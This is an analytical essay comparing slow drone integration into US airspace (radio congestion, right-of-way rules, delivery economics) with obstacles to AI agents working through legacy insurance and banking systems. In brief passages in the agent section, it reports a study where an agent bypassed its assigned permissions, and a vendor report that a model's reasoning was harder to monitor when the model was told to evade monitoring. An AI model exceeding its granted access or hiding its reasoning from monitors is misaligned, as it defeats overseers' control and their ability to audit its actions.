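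The FAA generally forbids small drones from carrying ADS-B Out. Its main reason is that too many transmitters would saturate the frequencies. Equipping every drone would warn the many pilots who have receivers, though not the crop duster's pilot, who has none. Part 108 would keep the restriction, according to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm.

ADS-B in the United States uses two frequencies. The 1090 MHz frequency also carries signals from radar transponders and collision-avoidance systems, while 978 MHz carries only ADS-B. *Collision Avoidance Capabilities in High-Density Airspace Using the Universal Access Transceiver ADS-B* (2024), a simulation study from Brigham Young University, explains how messages collide on 978 MHz. A message can start at any of 3,200 moments each second, and each transmitter picks one pseudo-randomly. If two transmitters pick the same moment, their messages overlap,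 and a receiver in range of both may decode neither.

If *n* drones are in range and each sends one message a second, the chance that none of their messages starts at the same moment as a given aircraft's is (1 − 1/3,200)ⁿ. That is about 65 percent with 1,400 drones and about 1 percent with 14,000. The formula leaves out partial overlaps, which make the aircraft's message less likely to be received, and signal strength, which can make it more likely, because a receiver can often decode a strong message over a faint one.

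Transmission power therefore matters as much as the number of drones. Guterres, Jones and colleagues modelled both in *ADS-B Surveillance System Performance with Small UAS at Low Altitudes* (2017) for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the FAA. Controllers who keep aircraft three miles apart need each aircraft's new position within three seconds 95 percent of the time. To meet this, a ground station must decode about 60 percent of messages, which gives a chance of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent, that at least one of three gets through.

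When drones transmitted at 1 watt, roughly the power of a mobile phone, one drone per two square kilometres cut the station's success rate to 50 percent, and one per square kilometre cut it to 25 percent. At 0.01 watts, the success rate was 82 percent with one drone per square kilometre and 38 percent with five. Other drones might still receive this weaker signal up to a few miles away. Guterres and colleagues concluded that regulators could keep ADS-B working for everyone by balancing transmission power against drone density.

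The FAA had asked for this analysis but rejected much of its conclusion. In *Possible Impact of Small UAS Transmitting on 1090MHz* (2019), a paper circulated by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, FAA specialists argued that manufacturers cannot accurately control power below 1 watt and that regulators cannot effectively enforce such a limit. They therefore considered only the 1-watt results, and concluded that one drone per two square kilometres over a large city would "cripple" surveillance on either frequency.

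A European analysis in the same paper gave milder results for low power. With three drones per square kilometre, a ground station's range fell by up to 8 percent when the drones transmitted at a tenth of a watt, and by up to 41 percent at 1 watt. The Brigham Young study also found that modest changes to the message system could let many more drones use it safely. According to uAvionix's *UK CAA Clears 978 MHz UAT ADS-B for Drones*, Britain's regulator has cleared drones to use the 978 MHz frequency. The company makes ADS-B equipment and would profit from wider use, but the British decision suggests that the American ban is a choice as well as a technical necessity. Congestion limits the use of high-power transmitters, but the case against low-power ones depends on the FAA's doubts about enforcement.

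Every ADS-B transmitter also needs a unique 24-bit address, and these are scarce. In 2018 the United States had at most 600,000 to spare, while the FAA expected more than a million small drones by 2025. The spare addresses would have covered the 424,000 commercial drones on the active registry, but not the much larger hobby fleet.

### The missing plan for two-way communication

FAA officials told GAO that drones will need a new technology to exchange information with other aircraft. Most drones can receive ADS-B messages but are not allowed to send them, so a drone's operator may know about a nearby plane whose pilot is unaware of the drone. The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, and it expects the first parts of such a system to work by about 2035.

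GAO found that the FAA had no detailed plan for including drones in the airspace. One FAA roadmap shows work on drone detection and avoidance from 2024 to 2030 but lists only four milestones, all in 2025 and 2026. The FAA had not decided which organisations would do what, how much the work would cost or which technical steps had to come first. Its officials also had no long-term plan for direct radio links between aircraft, and said the industry should determine its own needs.

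The officials blamed limited resources, which they had used for the BVLOS rule and for waivers. Each waiver application needs its own assessment because there are no common standards for detect-and-avoid equipment. The staff who might write those standards therefore spend part of their time on assessments that the standards would make unnecessary. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and milestones. The Department of Transportation agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

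### Who pays to adapt

Under today's Part 107 rules, drones must give way to other aircraft, so their operators need a way to detect aircraft such as crop dusters. The proposed Part 108 would reverse this priority in much of the low-altitude airspace. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened public comment on the proposal, describes it as giving drones "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft". Drones would still have to yield to an aircraft that broadcasts its position, or that is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. They would also have to yield in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) and over the most densely populated areas.

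None of these exceptions protects the silent crop duster over a field, so its pilot would have to give way to the drone. The drone would not need a sensor that could detect the crop duster. The proposal requires drones to detect silent aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS objects that population density is a good guide to how many people a falling drone might hit, but a poor guide to how many aircraft a drone might meet. Farmland has few people, but crop dusters work there at the same heights as drones.

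The dispute is largely about who should pay for the equipment that lets drones detect manned aircraft. Drone companies could buy sensors that detect aircraft not broadcasting their position, but the sensors add weight and limit which drones are suitable. Some manufacturers call even the limited requirement in the FAA's proposal unrealistic. Existing pilots could instead buy transmitters. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out on all manned aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden. Under its proposal, pilots who choose not to broadcast would lose priority over drones.

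Pilots would have to buy a transmitter or take on the duty of avoiding drones so that other people could receive parcels. That choice is hardest on the least-equipped pilots. A glider may have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter. In 2022 the US Hang Gliding & Paragliding Association told the FAA that its members cannot give way to drones, which are hard to see and can be much faster and more manoeuvrable. Some pilots also worry that the authorities would use ADS-B to enforce noise rules.

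The drone companies also have reasonable arguments. A beacon would make an aircraft visible to drones and to every suitably equipped pilot, and one beacon per aircraft might cost less in total than extra sensors on every drone. The FAA hopes for a cheap portable device that works without an electrical system. It has written standards for one type of low-cost beacon, but at the time of GAO's review no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of development costs. Government tests of portable ADS-B devices in 2024 showed that the device's position in the cockpit, its angle and the aircraft's structure can each weaken the signal, and that these losses can multiply.

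More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on Part 108 discussed the right-of-way proposal. DroneXL, a trade publication, argues that the dispute over this proposal is the real reason the final rule is late. The dispute probably explains much of the delay since August 2025. It may also explain some of the earlier delay, because the advisory committee had recommended a similar change and the FAA doubted that silent aircraft could give way. But the FAA was also late with the small-drone rule, which did not change the traditional right of way, so the dispute is unlikely to explain the whole delay.

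Patrikar and colleagues want drones to do most of the adapting, using software pilots that other pilots cannot distinguish from human ones, so that the existing system can stay as it is. The glider pilot would then have no new expenses, but drones would have to wait until software could do nearly everything a pilot does.

### A separate traffic system for drones

Drone companies can avoid some of these problems by building their own traffic system. In drone traffic management, operators share their planned flights through private data services and change any that conflict. During flight, the system checks that each drone stays within its assigned space. The FAA sets the rules, but its controllers do not direct the drones. Part 108 would require most operators to use these services, and a companion rule, Part 146, would let the FAA approve and supervise the companies that provide them.

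The FAA and NASA are testing this arrangement with companies in North Texas. They make real deliveries, often under BVLOS waivers, while the agencies collect data on how well the companies coordinate. The FAA concluded from the trials that the industry can run much of the system itself, because the participating companies committed to a common technical standard. The trials are one of the clearer successes in drone integration because several companies shared airspace without adding each flight to a controller's workload, and the FAA gained evidence for its rule.

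The shared flight plans do not help a drone avoid a crop duster, however, because aircraft outside the system do not appear in them. An Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025) describes the system as "strictly a drone-to-drone service" that is not currently compatible with air traffic control technology. The companies could build it quickly alongside the existing airspace system because they left out crewed aircraft, but their drones still have to fly among those aircraft.

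### When old infrastructure delays a newcomer

Four features of airspace made it particularly slow to admit drones, and the same features can help to predict delays elsewhere.

Drones shared airspace with manned aircraft, and integration is much easier where they do not. Part 108 would not require drones to yield in "shielded" areas, where the FAA does not expect manned aircraft. A drone inspecting a power line at close range may therefore need much less equipment than an otherwise identical drone crossing a field to deliver a parcel.

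Detection errors could also be dangerous. A drone that mistakes a bird for a plane only makes an unnecessary turn, but one that fails to detect a crop duster may hit it and kill the pilot. Developers therefore needed evidence that a system worked before they released it, rather than correcting it after accidents. That evidence had to come from test flights, which the FAA restricted.

The airspace system had limited radio frequencies, aircraft addresses and controller attention. It could handle a few drones with almost no changes, which helps explain why the FAA could grant waivers long before it could write a general rule. A successful trial with ten drones is weak evidence that the system can handle ten thousand.

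Finally, the law required every drone to give way to existing airspace users. Those users therefore had little reason to buy new equipment, and they could object when the FAA proposed to change the rule. Faster drones or better software would not have settled the dispute over who should give way. An AI agent that works through an insurer's mainframe also shares a system with existing users, but the clerks who use it have no legal priority over the agent, and the insurer can decide who has to adapt.

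## Whether rules or costs held drones back

The FAA was slow to permit drone flights out of the operator's sight because sharing airspace is difficult, but this doesn't show that companies would have made many such flights if allowed. Drone delivery might have stayed rare anyway if the aircraft were too expensive, too loud or too weak.

Many people in the industry blame the rules. A columnist for Commercial UAV News, who trained as a pilot to find out why drones were slow to enter the airspace, concluded in 2026 that the cause was regulation, not technology. Reason's *Government regulations are keeping drone delivery grounded* (2026) blames the airline-level certification that the FAA demands for flights out of sight, although Evergy needed only a waiver to inspect its power lines. In *Regulating Drone Delivery*, a 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Eyre attributes the failure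 to scale partly to technology and partly to federal rules. That explanation is more plausible, but Eyre doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

If rules were the main obstacle, drone delivery should have become common in countries that allowed it earlier, and American deliveries should have jumped when the FAA relaxed a restriction. If cost was the main obstacle, services that had permission to fly should have stayed small or shut down, and deliveries should have grown after aircraft became cheaper.

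The evidence is fairly clear that rules held back commercial use of small drones flown within sight. Hobbyists were already flying the same machines, so price, battery and noise cannot explain why businesses had to wait. The commercial fleet also grew quickly once Part 107 allowed businesses to fly. Delivery is harder to judge because almost nobody in the United States could try it legally.

### Countries that allowed delivery earlier

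Zipline went to Rwanda because it could not legally fly in the United States. In *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, a Zipline investor, co-founder Keller Rinaudo Cliffton recalls that most investors turned the company down because its plan was illegal there. Rwanda's government granted an exemption, and President Paul Kagame launched the blood-delivery service in October 2016, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

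Even with permission to fly, Zipline served only one of the 21 hospitals in its contract for the first nine months. Cliffton says the aircraft was about 15 percent of the problem, and the rest included stock control, maintenance, ordering and links to the health system. Each delivery cost Zipline $300, and it charged $30. It cut the cost to $120 the next year, then to $75, $40, $28, $18 and now $12. In the early years, aircraft often came down by parachute. The FAA would probably have wanted Zipline to fix such failures before it began commercial flights, but in Rwanda the company fixed them while it was already making deliveries.

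A hospital that has run out of blood will pay much more for speed than someone ordering a meal. Contrary Research reports that in 2022 Rwanda had two hubs able to make up to 500 deliveries a day. By 2026 the network served more than 800 health facilities and supplied 75 percent of blood products outside the capital, according to the newsletter Wyde. A medical service for much of a country may therefore need only hundreds of flights a day. Rwanda is good evidence that government consent was enough to start drone delivery, but it is only weak evidence that consent creates a mass market.

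Australia is a closer match, because its suburbs have detached houses, good roads and high wages. Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began commercial flights there in 2019. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), a presentation by a member of Wing's policy staff, says the company was making more than 1,000 deliveries a day in Logan, near Brisbane, in 2022. Unmanned Airspace reported that in 2024 the Australian regulator let each Wing pilot oversee 50 drones at once, triple the earlier limit.

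But the service did not keep growing. Wing's general manager put deliveries across Australia at about 1,000 a day in 2023, the year the company left Canberra. Two years later, in late 2025, the regulator, CASA, still listed north Canberra as an approved area on its *Drone delivery services* page. Wing stopped delivering in Australia on 16 January 2026, according to *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations* (Nelson, 2026).

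Wing said it left Australia to concentrate on rising demand in the United States. A company with limited staff and aircraft may leave a profitable small market for a bigger one, so the closure doesn't prove that Wing was losing money there. Still, if lack of permission had been the only obstacle, deliveries should have kept growing after 2022.

Despite four years of official encouragement in China, drones had carried only a tiny share of orders for Meituan, a food-delivery company, by the end of 2024. The government named the "low-altitude economy", which includes delivery drones, as a source of national growth in March 2024, and Meituan has flown orders in Shenzhen since 2021, mostly to pick-up kiosks. It reported about 450,000 drone orders in total by then, fewer than its human couriers typically carry in an hour. That total is nearly two years old and may have grown a lot since. The share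 was probably small because couriers on scooters are cheap and apartments in China's crowded cities have no gardens where drones could lower meals. China's rules are also strict in some respects, since the armed forces control most of its airspace.

None of these countries differs from the United States only in its rules:

| Country | Private aircraft at low altitude | Usual alternative to a drone | Who pays | Where customers are |
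|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Many | Courier in a car, on good roads | Customers, shops and investors | Mostly spread-out suburbs |
| Rwanda | Very few | Long drives on poor, hilly roads | Government, with US support | Hospitals and clinics, many of them remote |
| Australia | Fewer than in the US | Courier in a car, on good roads | Customers, shops and investors | Spread-out suburbs |
| China | Very few | Courier on a scooter | Customers and companies, with local subsidies | Dense blocks of apartments |

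The spread of medical drones in Rwanda is partly a result of what governments chose to fund. Cliffton describes a $550 million partnership between Zipline and the US State Department that covers several countries. Tanis (2026), in *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare*, reported that Washington was cutting other aid to Rwanda at the same time.

### American growth before the general rule

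Drone delivery in the United States grew quickly while Part 108 was unfinished. Zipline (2026) announced in July that it had made more than 2.5 million deliveries, one million of them in the past year, and that about 70 percent of its flights were now in the United States. Cliffton put Zipline's total at almost 5,000 flights a day, which implies about 3,500 in the United States. Wing's counts are less consistent. Raju's slides listed "over 800,000" deliveries in May 2026, and four weeks later a company announcement in sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026) gave "well over one million".

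The FAA had been relaxing its rules one company at a time, so drone companies could grow without a general rule even if the rules had been holding them back. Zipline's first American permission required one pilot for each aircraft. The FAA then raised the limit to three, six, 20, 40 and eventually 100 aircraft per pilot. Wing's pilots may each oversee 32 drones under its air-carrier certificate and 100 under Part 107, which normally limits a pilot to one.

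Aircraft also improved over the same period, and customers became more willing to order. Zipline launched its new home-delivery aircraft commercially only in January 2025. Its first Dallas site took ten weeks to reach 100 deliveries a day, according to Food On Demand, and Wyde reports that new sites now take two days. Permissions, aircraft and public familiarity all changed within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from the timing of the growth how much each contributed.

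### How a limit on supervision raises the price

A rule can also hold back a technology by making it expensive, without forbidding it. If a pilot costs *w* dollars an hour and watches *r* drones, each drone makes *d* deliveries an hour, and everything else costs *c* dollars per delivery, then

cost per delivery = *w* / (*r* × *d*) + *c*

Suppose the pilot costs $60 an hour, each drone makes two deliveries an hour, and the aircraft, maintenance, sites and loading cost another $8 per delivery. Wyde gives Zipline's median flight as three minutes, so two deliveries an hour leaves plenty of time for loading, charging and waiting for orders. For comparison, a courier who makes two and a half deliveries an hour, and whose time and car cost $25 an hour, costs $10 per delivery.

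| Drones per pilot | Pilot's share of each delivery | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $38.00 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $18.00 |
| 6 | $5.00 | $13.00 |
| 20 | $1.50 | $9.50 |
| 32 | $0.94 | $8.94 |
| 100 | $0.30 | $8.30 |

With one drone per pilot, the flight is legal but costs almost four times as much as the courier. The drone costs the same as the courier at 15 drones per pilot. After that the rule matters much less, and going from 20 drones per pilot to 100 saves only $1.20.

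The permitted ratio also lowers costs only if there are enough orders. Wing's air-carrier permission limits each pilot to six bases as well as 32 drones. If each base has two drones in the air, the pilot is watching 12, and the pilot's share of the cost rises from 94 cents to $2.50. The total cost is then $10.50, more than the courier's.

These inputs are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on *c*. If everything except the pilot cost $12, the drone would cost more than the courier even without a pilot. Zipline's early costs in Rwanda were far above that, although its aircraft flew much longer routes. Drones can compete with a courier carrying one hot dinner, but probably not with a van full of parcels that can wait a day. If a driver and van cost $50 an hour and deliver 20 parcels in that time, each parcel costs $2.50.

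Cliffton said in the podcast that in the summer of 2026 the full cost of a Zipline delivery was falling below the cost of using a car. He has an interest in saying so. If he is right, American drone delivery became competitive only recently, after the cost of the pilot and the other costs had both fallen. A general rule in 2020 that still required one pilot per drone would have changed very little.

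### Payload and noise

Wing's drone carries about one kilogram to a customer up to 10 kilometres away. Amazon's weighs 37 kilograms, carries 2.27 kilograms and flies up to 12 kilometres from the warehouse, according to Information Age's *Amazon’s delivery drones heading Down Under* (2026). Neither could carry a family's weekly shopping in one trip, however loose the rules. Larger batteries and motors would let them carry more, but would also make them heavier and usually louder.

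Noise is already a problem. Residents of Richardson, Texas, complained of drone noise for 13 hours a day, and opponents in Texas and Massachusetts have formed protest groups. Amazon compares the sound to a passing car and says that fewer than 1 percent of customer inquiries concern noise. That figure is weak evidence, because the people most annoyed may be neighbours who never ordered anything. Zipline keeps its aircraft 100 metres up and lowers a small pod on a cable, which Cliffton says is much quieter for people below.

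Noise is hard to classify as either a cost or a rule. The price of a delivery doesn't include the disturbance to neighbours, but enough angry neighbours may persuade a town to oppose the service. Eyre warned that rapid growth could provoke such a backlash. Noise may therefore limit drone delivery more in the next few years than it did when there were hardly any flights.

### What people expected

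In 2016 the FAA published two independent forecasts that were hard to reconcile. One had commercial drone sales reaching 2.7 million by 2020, and the other had a commercial fleet of about 542,500 in that year. Mercatus Center's *FAA Projections Reflect Deep Uncertainty about the Effect of Regulations* attributed the difference to doubt about how the rules would affect the market. But both forecasts assumed the same rules, with daytime flights, within sight, and one drone per pilot. The forecasters disagreed about what buyers would do under those rules. (Part of the gap is also natural, because a drone that crashes still counts as a sale.)

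At the end of 2025, the active commercial registry was still well below even the lower forecast, and the FAA now expects the fleet to reach roughly that level only in 2030, ten years later than it forecast in 2016. Stricter rules cannot explain this shortfall, because the rules became looser than the forecasters had assumed. Demand was probably weaker than they thought, at least for flights within the pilot's sight.

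People in the industry made the opposite mistake about delivery, expecting it to take longer than it did. Morris (2015), in *Drone roundtable*, asked three specialists which use of drones was closer to 50 years away than ten. Gretchen West, a former AUVSI executive, chose delivery, and the lawyer Lisa Ellman agreed. Eleven years later, companies make thousands of deliveries a day. Ellman also doubted that drones would deliver to apartments in New York and Washington, and that doubt has held up better, since companies have expanded mostly among suburban houses.

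The third specialist, James Grimsley of the University of Oklahoma, pointed out that the rules kept companies from trying most uses, so nobody could quickly discover which ones would pay. This helps explain the errors. Forecasts for American farming, for instance, were based on Japan, where farmland is scarce and often steep. Besides delaying good ideas, the restrictions kept bad ones in the forecasts for longer.

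Some people in online debates hoped to use drones as a guide to how governments would cope with AI. One doubted that drone rules would take 20 years to settle. Another wanted to start counting from the first major military use, or from the year a civilian could cheaply buy a drone able to carry a small bomb. The first person could still be right if the count starts with the 2012 Act, 14 years ago, but is already wrong if it starts with military use in the early 2000s.

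Current forecasts are bold again. Uber and Zipline aim for one million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029, according to Fortune (2026). Reaching that from Zipline's 5,000 a day in mid-2026 would require deliveries to double about every five and a half months for three and a half years. Cliffton expects more than 30,000 flights a day by the end of 2026, which will be an early test of these forecasts.

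### How much of the delay the rules caused

Rules caused nearly all of the delay to commercial drone flights within the pilot's sight. They probably caused much less of the delay to large unmanned aircraft in controlled airspace, because controllers could not yet handle such aircraft safely among ordinary traffic.

The evidence on delivery is mixed. The United States has about 13 times as many people as Australia, so Wing's 1,000 deliveries a day in Australia in 2022 would be equivalent to about 13,000 a day in America. With Zipline at about 3,500 a day and Wing in the thousands, the United States probably did not reach that rate before 2026, at least four years after Australia. Wing flew in both countries, so a lack of suitable aircraft cannot explain most of that gap. But the Australian service may have depended on Alphabet's willingness to lose money, and it later closed.

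A fair guess is that rules account for about half of the six-year delay in routine delivery flights, though anything from a third to two thirds seems defensible. Earlier permission might have brought in more customers and cut costs sooner, in which case the rules did more harm than the comparison with Australia suggests. Or it might have led to several years of expensive, noisy flights that few people wanted, in which case the rules did less harm.

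Drones are only one case, and people discuss them here partly because they were slow to spread. The Commercial UAV News columnist contrasted them with personal computers and smartphones, which spread without anyone's approval. A forecaster who had used smartphones as the model for AI agents would have reached the opposite conclusion with equally little evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that rules usually delay capable machines by several years, and thinks the drone record is twice as likely if that is true as if it is false. The record should then raise the forecaster's probability only to two in three. The increase should be smaller if the forecaster chose drones because they were slow.

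The drone record therefore cannot be used to estimate how many years AI agents will be delayed, but the arithmetic of supervision applies better to them. Suppose a clerk needs 15 minutes to settle an insurance claim and 12 minutes to check an agent's decision properly. If the law requires a check on every claim, the agent saves only a fifth of the clerk's time, which may not justify the cost of installing it. If the clerk has to check only one claim in 20, the saving is 96 percent. A requirement to check every claim could therefore keep insurers from using the agent for years, even if the law allowed them to use it.

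## How far older computer systems slow AI agents

Suppose a customer of the insurer with the 1980s mainframe sells her car four months into a one-year policy. She paid $1,200 in advance, so the insurer owes her $800 for the remaining eight months. A clerk would open her record, cancel the policy, enter the refund and send a letter. An AI agent can read her email and calculate the refund in seconds, but it has to make the payment through a system designed for clerks.

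### Six obstacles to one refund

The agent first needs permission to use the mainframe. Each employee typically has a login with its own limits, so a clerk might refund up to $1,000 and need a supervisor for more. If the agent borrows a clerk's login, the records will show that the clerk paid the refund, and the agent can do everything else the clerk can do. The insurer could instead give the agent its own account. The American bank BNY does something similar. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the bank had more than 100 "digital employees" in April, with their own tasks, managers and email addresses.

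Limiting what an agent can do in a system is harder than giving it an account. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it. The agent could still bypass those permissions when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

The agent also needs a way to enter the refund. A mainframe terminal typically shows screens of text, and clerks move through them with function keys and short codes. Refunding a policy may require a sequence of screens that each new clerk has to memorise, rather than a single command.

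The data can mislead anyone who reads it literally. Suppose a finance company paid the $1,200 and the customer was repaying it in instalments. The refund should then go to the finance company, but the only sign of the financing is the letter F in a field labelled "remarks", because a programmer in 1991 had nowhere else to put it. Nobody wrote down what F means, though every experienced clerk knows.

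Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, which tested AI models as support agents for a simulated online retailer. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", but the retailer's database listed the name as "VortexLabs", without a space. Three models searched with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. In another task, GPT-5 had to identify support messages about returns. It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund because a child had used their card, although the message mentioned that the package had arrived. Even the best model failed about 40 percent of the 150 tasks in December 2025. Newer models probably fail much less often, but no model can look up a rule that clerks remember but nobody has written down.

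A wrong refund gets harder to reverse as time passes. Many mainframes collect the day's payments and send them to the bank overnight, so a clerk who notices the mistake in the afternoon can delete the entry. By the next morning, the insurer has to ask for the money back. If the agent cancelled the wrong customer's policy, the police may stop that customer for driving uninsured before anyone notices the error, and correcting the database won't undo the stop.

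An auditor may later ask why the insurer paid. The mainframe's log shows which account entered $800 and when, but not which email the agent had read or which rule it had applied. The agent's inputs and actions are fairly easy to save, but its written reasoning is less dependable as evidence. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, at least in tests where it was told to evade monitoring.

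Finally, the insurer has to decide whether a person must approve each refund. As with claims, a slow check on every refund would use up most of the time the agent saves.

### Three ways into the mainframe

Programmers can build the agent a dedicated interface (an application programming interface, or API). It might accept a policy number and a cancellation date, work out the refund, and refuse anything above $1,000. This is the safest way to give the agent access, because the programmers decide what it can do. They can also add a log, a 24-hour hold on payments and the rule about the letter F. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built such a layer around its production tools, so that the agent never used the underlying systems directly. But the programmers can include the rule about F only if somebody tells them about it, and they have to do similar work for address changes,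 claims and every other task.

A shared connection standard reduces the number of connectors a company has to build. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. It sets a format for telling an AI model which actions a program offers and what information each action needs. An insurer with five AI products and 40 internal systems would need up to 200 connectors if it linked every pair separately. With a shared standard it would need about 45, one for each product and each system.

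However, somebody still has to write the mainframe's connector, and the standard doesn't define what the data means. The simulated retailer already used MCP, so the models that searched for "Vortex Labs" had a working connection, but they still gave the customer a wrong answer.

The agent can also operate the terminal as a clerk does, by reading an image of the screen and sending keystrokes. Companies have long used scripted software for this, but a script can fail when a field moves, whereas an AI agent can adjust. This saves the insurer a lot, because the mainframe doesn't have to change. Replacing a bank's core system can take five years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026).

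Screen-operating agents have improved quickly but still make many mistakes on long jobs. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard ranks models on 108 computer tasks, most of which take a person more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 21 percent of them. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, has the best score at 44 percent, or 78 percent with credit for partly finished work. Claude Opus 5 is also listed at 31 percent at what looks like the same setting, so the result seems to depend on details of the test. The newest models are not on the list. OpenAI reports only a partial-credit score for GPT-6 Astra, which earned 72.6 percent on a subset of the tasks that needs no internet access, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

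A refund takes far fewer steps than the leaderboard's tasks, which average more than 250. If each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, then a 44 percent completion rate over 250 steps means *p*²⁵⁰ = 0.44, so *p* is about 0.997. A refund of 20 steps would then succeed about 94 percent of the time. This is a rough guide, because mistakes cluster in the difficult steps and agents can correct some of them. At that rate, an insurer that makes 1,000 refunds a day would have to find and fix about 60 bad ones, so it would be hard to justify running the agent without a clerk to check its work.

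| Obstacle | Purpose-built API | Shared standard (MCP) | Operating the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Programmers can set limits for the agent | The insurer must still set the limits | The agent gets all the powers of its login |
| Usable interface | Solved for each task that has an API | Solved once someone writes the connector | Mostly solved |
| Undocumented meaning | Solved where programmers know the rule | Remains | Remains |
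| Reversing a mistake | Programmers can add a delay | Remains, unless the connector adds a delay | Remains |
| Audit record | Easy to log each request | Easy to log each request | Possible with screen recordings, but slow to review |
| Human approval | Remains | Remains | Remains |

An insurer could sensibly combine these methods by letting the agent read records through the screen, where a mistake does little immediate harm, and make payments only through a small API with strict limits. This takes far less programming than building an API for every task, and it keeps the agent from using the clerk's other powers.

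### How much companies let agents do

Pan and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on agents in real use, although it is about a year old. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Only 86 of the survey responses concerned systems in use or in a pilot, and 60 of those answered a question about how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. Of those 60, 68 percent reported ten or fewer steps, and 47 percent reported fewer than five.

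Restrictions on what an agent may change matter more than a limit of ten steps, which wouldn't prevent it from making a refund through a well-designed API. Six of the 20 teams let their agents read information but not change anything, so an agent at a similar insurer could prepare the refund, but a clerk would have to enter it. Sixteen of the 20 had their agents follow a sequence that people had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of the system with strict automatic checks.

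These restrictions had more to do with reliability than with old computers. When the survey asked builders to rank their difficulties, 38 percent put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. In five of the 20 interview cases, connecting to older systems under existing security and compliance rules had limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it. The builders of an insurance claims agent, which was not one of the five, had a different problem. They learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' treatment approvals.

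Five in 20 may understate the effect of old systems, because Pan and colleagues studied agents that companies had deployed or piloted. A project stopped by a company's mainframe would not have been in the sample. The researchers also recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the companies were probably more advanced than average.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) helps explain why some working agents are not used routinely. It draws on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used AI mainly as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one had several agents working together. Four of the 12 companies had experimental systems that could do more than the companies allowed in everyday work.

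The study finds that agents often lack information because it is in scattered documents, in a company's own programming language, or on servers that an outside model may not access. It also finds that companies lack a way to verify an agent's output without a person. The insurer could explain the letter F by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, but would still need to know whether the agent had handled 10,000 refunds correctly, including those with another unusual code that nobody had mentioned.

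One company in the study, which had to follow safety rules, built a group of agents to assess what might go wrong with its product. The agents worked through possible malfunctions, judged their severity and produced a table of requirements, leaving only the final evaluation to a person. But the company couldn't use the system for safety work because it had to document the limits of the tool's behaviour, and it couldn't do that for a tool that might answer the same question differently each time.

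The company with the most advanced use of agents had a unified cloud platform and few old systems. That suggests modern infrastructure helps, though this is evidence from only one company. People at that company still had to check whether the agents' output made sense. Replacing the insurer's mainframe would probably let its agents do more, but the insurer would still need someone to check the refunds.

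### Adoption across industries

If old computers were the main obstacle, industries with the oldest systems should be the slowest to adopt AI. Banks are a good test, since a consultant quoted in Backbase's *The 57-year-old problem hiding in your core* (2026) had come across a 57-year-old core banking system.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, measured adoption from the annual reports that companies must file with the US securities regulator. They extracted the passages about AI and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to score each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4 (AI in production use, with an expected financial benefit). The combined share was 5 percent in 2022. Technology companies made up two thirds of those scoring 4 or 5.

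None of the banks or insurers scored 5. The published percentages imply that one of the 13 banks and two of the 23 insurers scored 4. But 12 of the 13 banks had AI in at least some products or operations, compared with about a third of energy and materials companies. Old systems may therefore hinder deep integration more than they hinder first use. Regulation and caution about customers' money would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can't show how much of it is due to mainframes.

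The scoring method also probably lowers banks' scores. A company scores 4 only if it writes about expected savings or revenue from AI, so a bank that used AI heavily without discussing either would score 3. The study measured AI in general, so a fraud detector that never acts without an employee counts as much as an agent that pays refunds.

Official surveys have the same limitation. Yu and colleagues quote the US Census Bureau's business survey, in which 19.8 percent of firms had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks as of late April 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 35.3 percent in late March. The figure for all firms was 10 percent in October 2025, but the bureau was then asking a narrower question, about AI in "the production of goods and services", so at least some of the increase comes from the new wording. Neither question covers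 whether the AI acts alone, and a manager answering for the firm may not know about staff who use AI without permission.

Business use of AI can grow quickly without much growth in agents. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own records, that the amount of text its models produced for ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Chat and other uses without agents accounted for the overwhelming majority. Chat probably spread first partly because an employee can paste a customer's email into a chat window without connecting anything to the mainframe.

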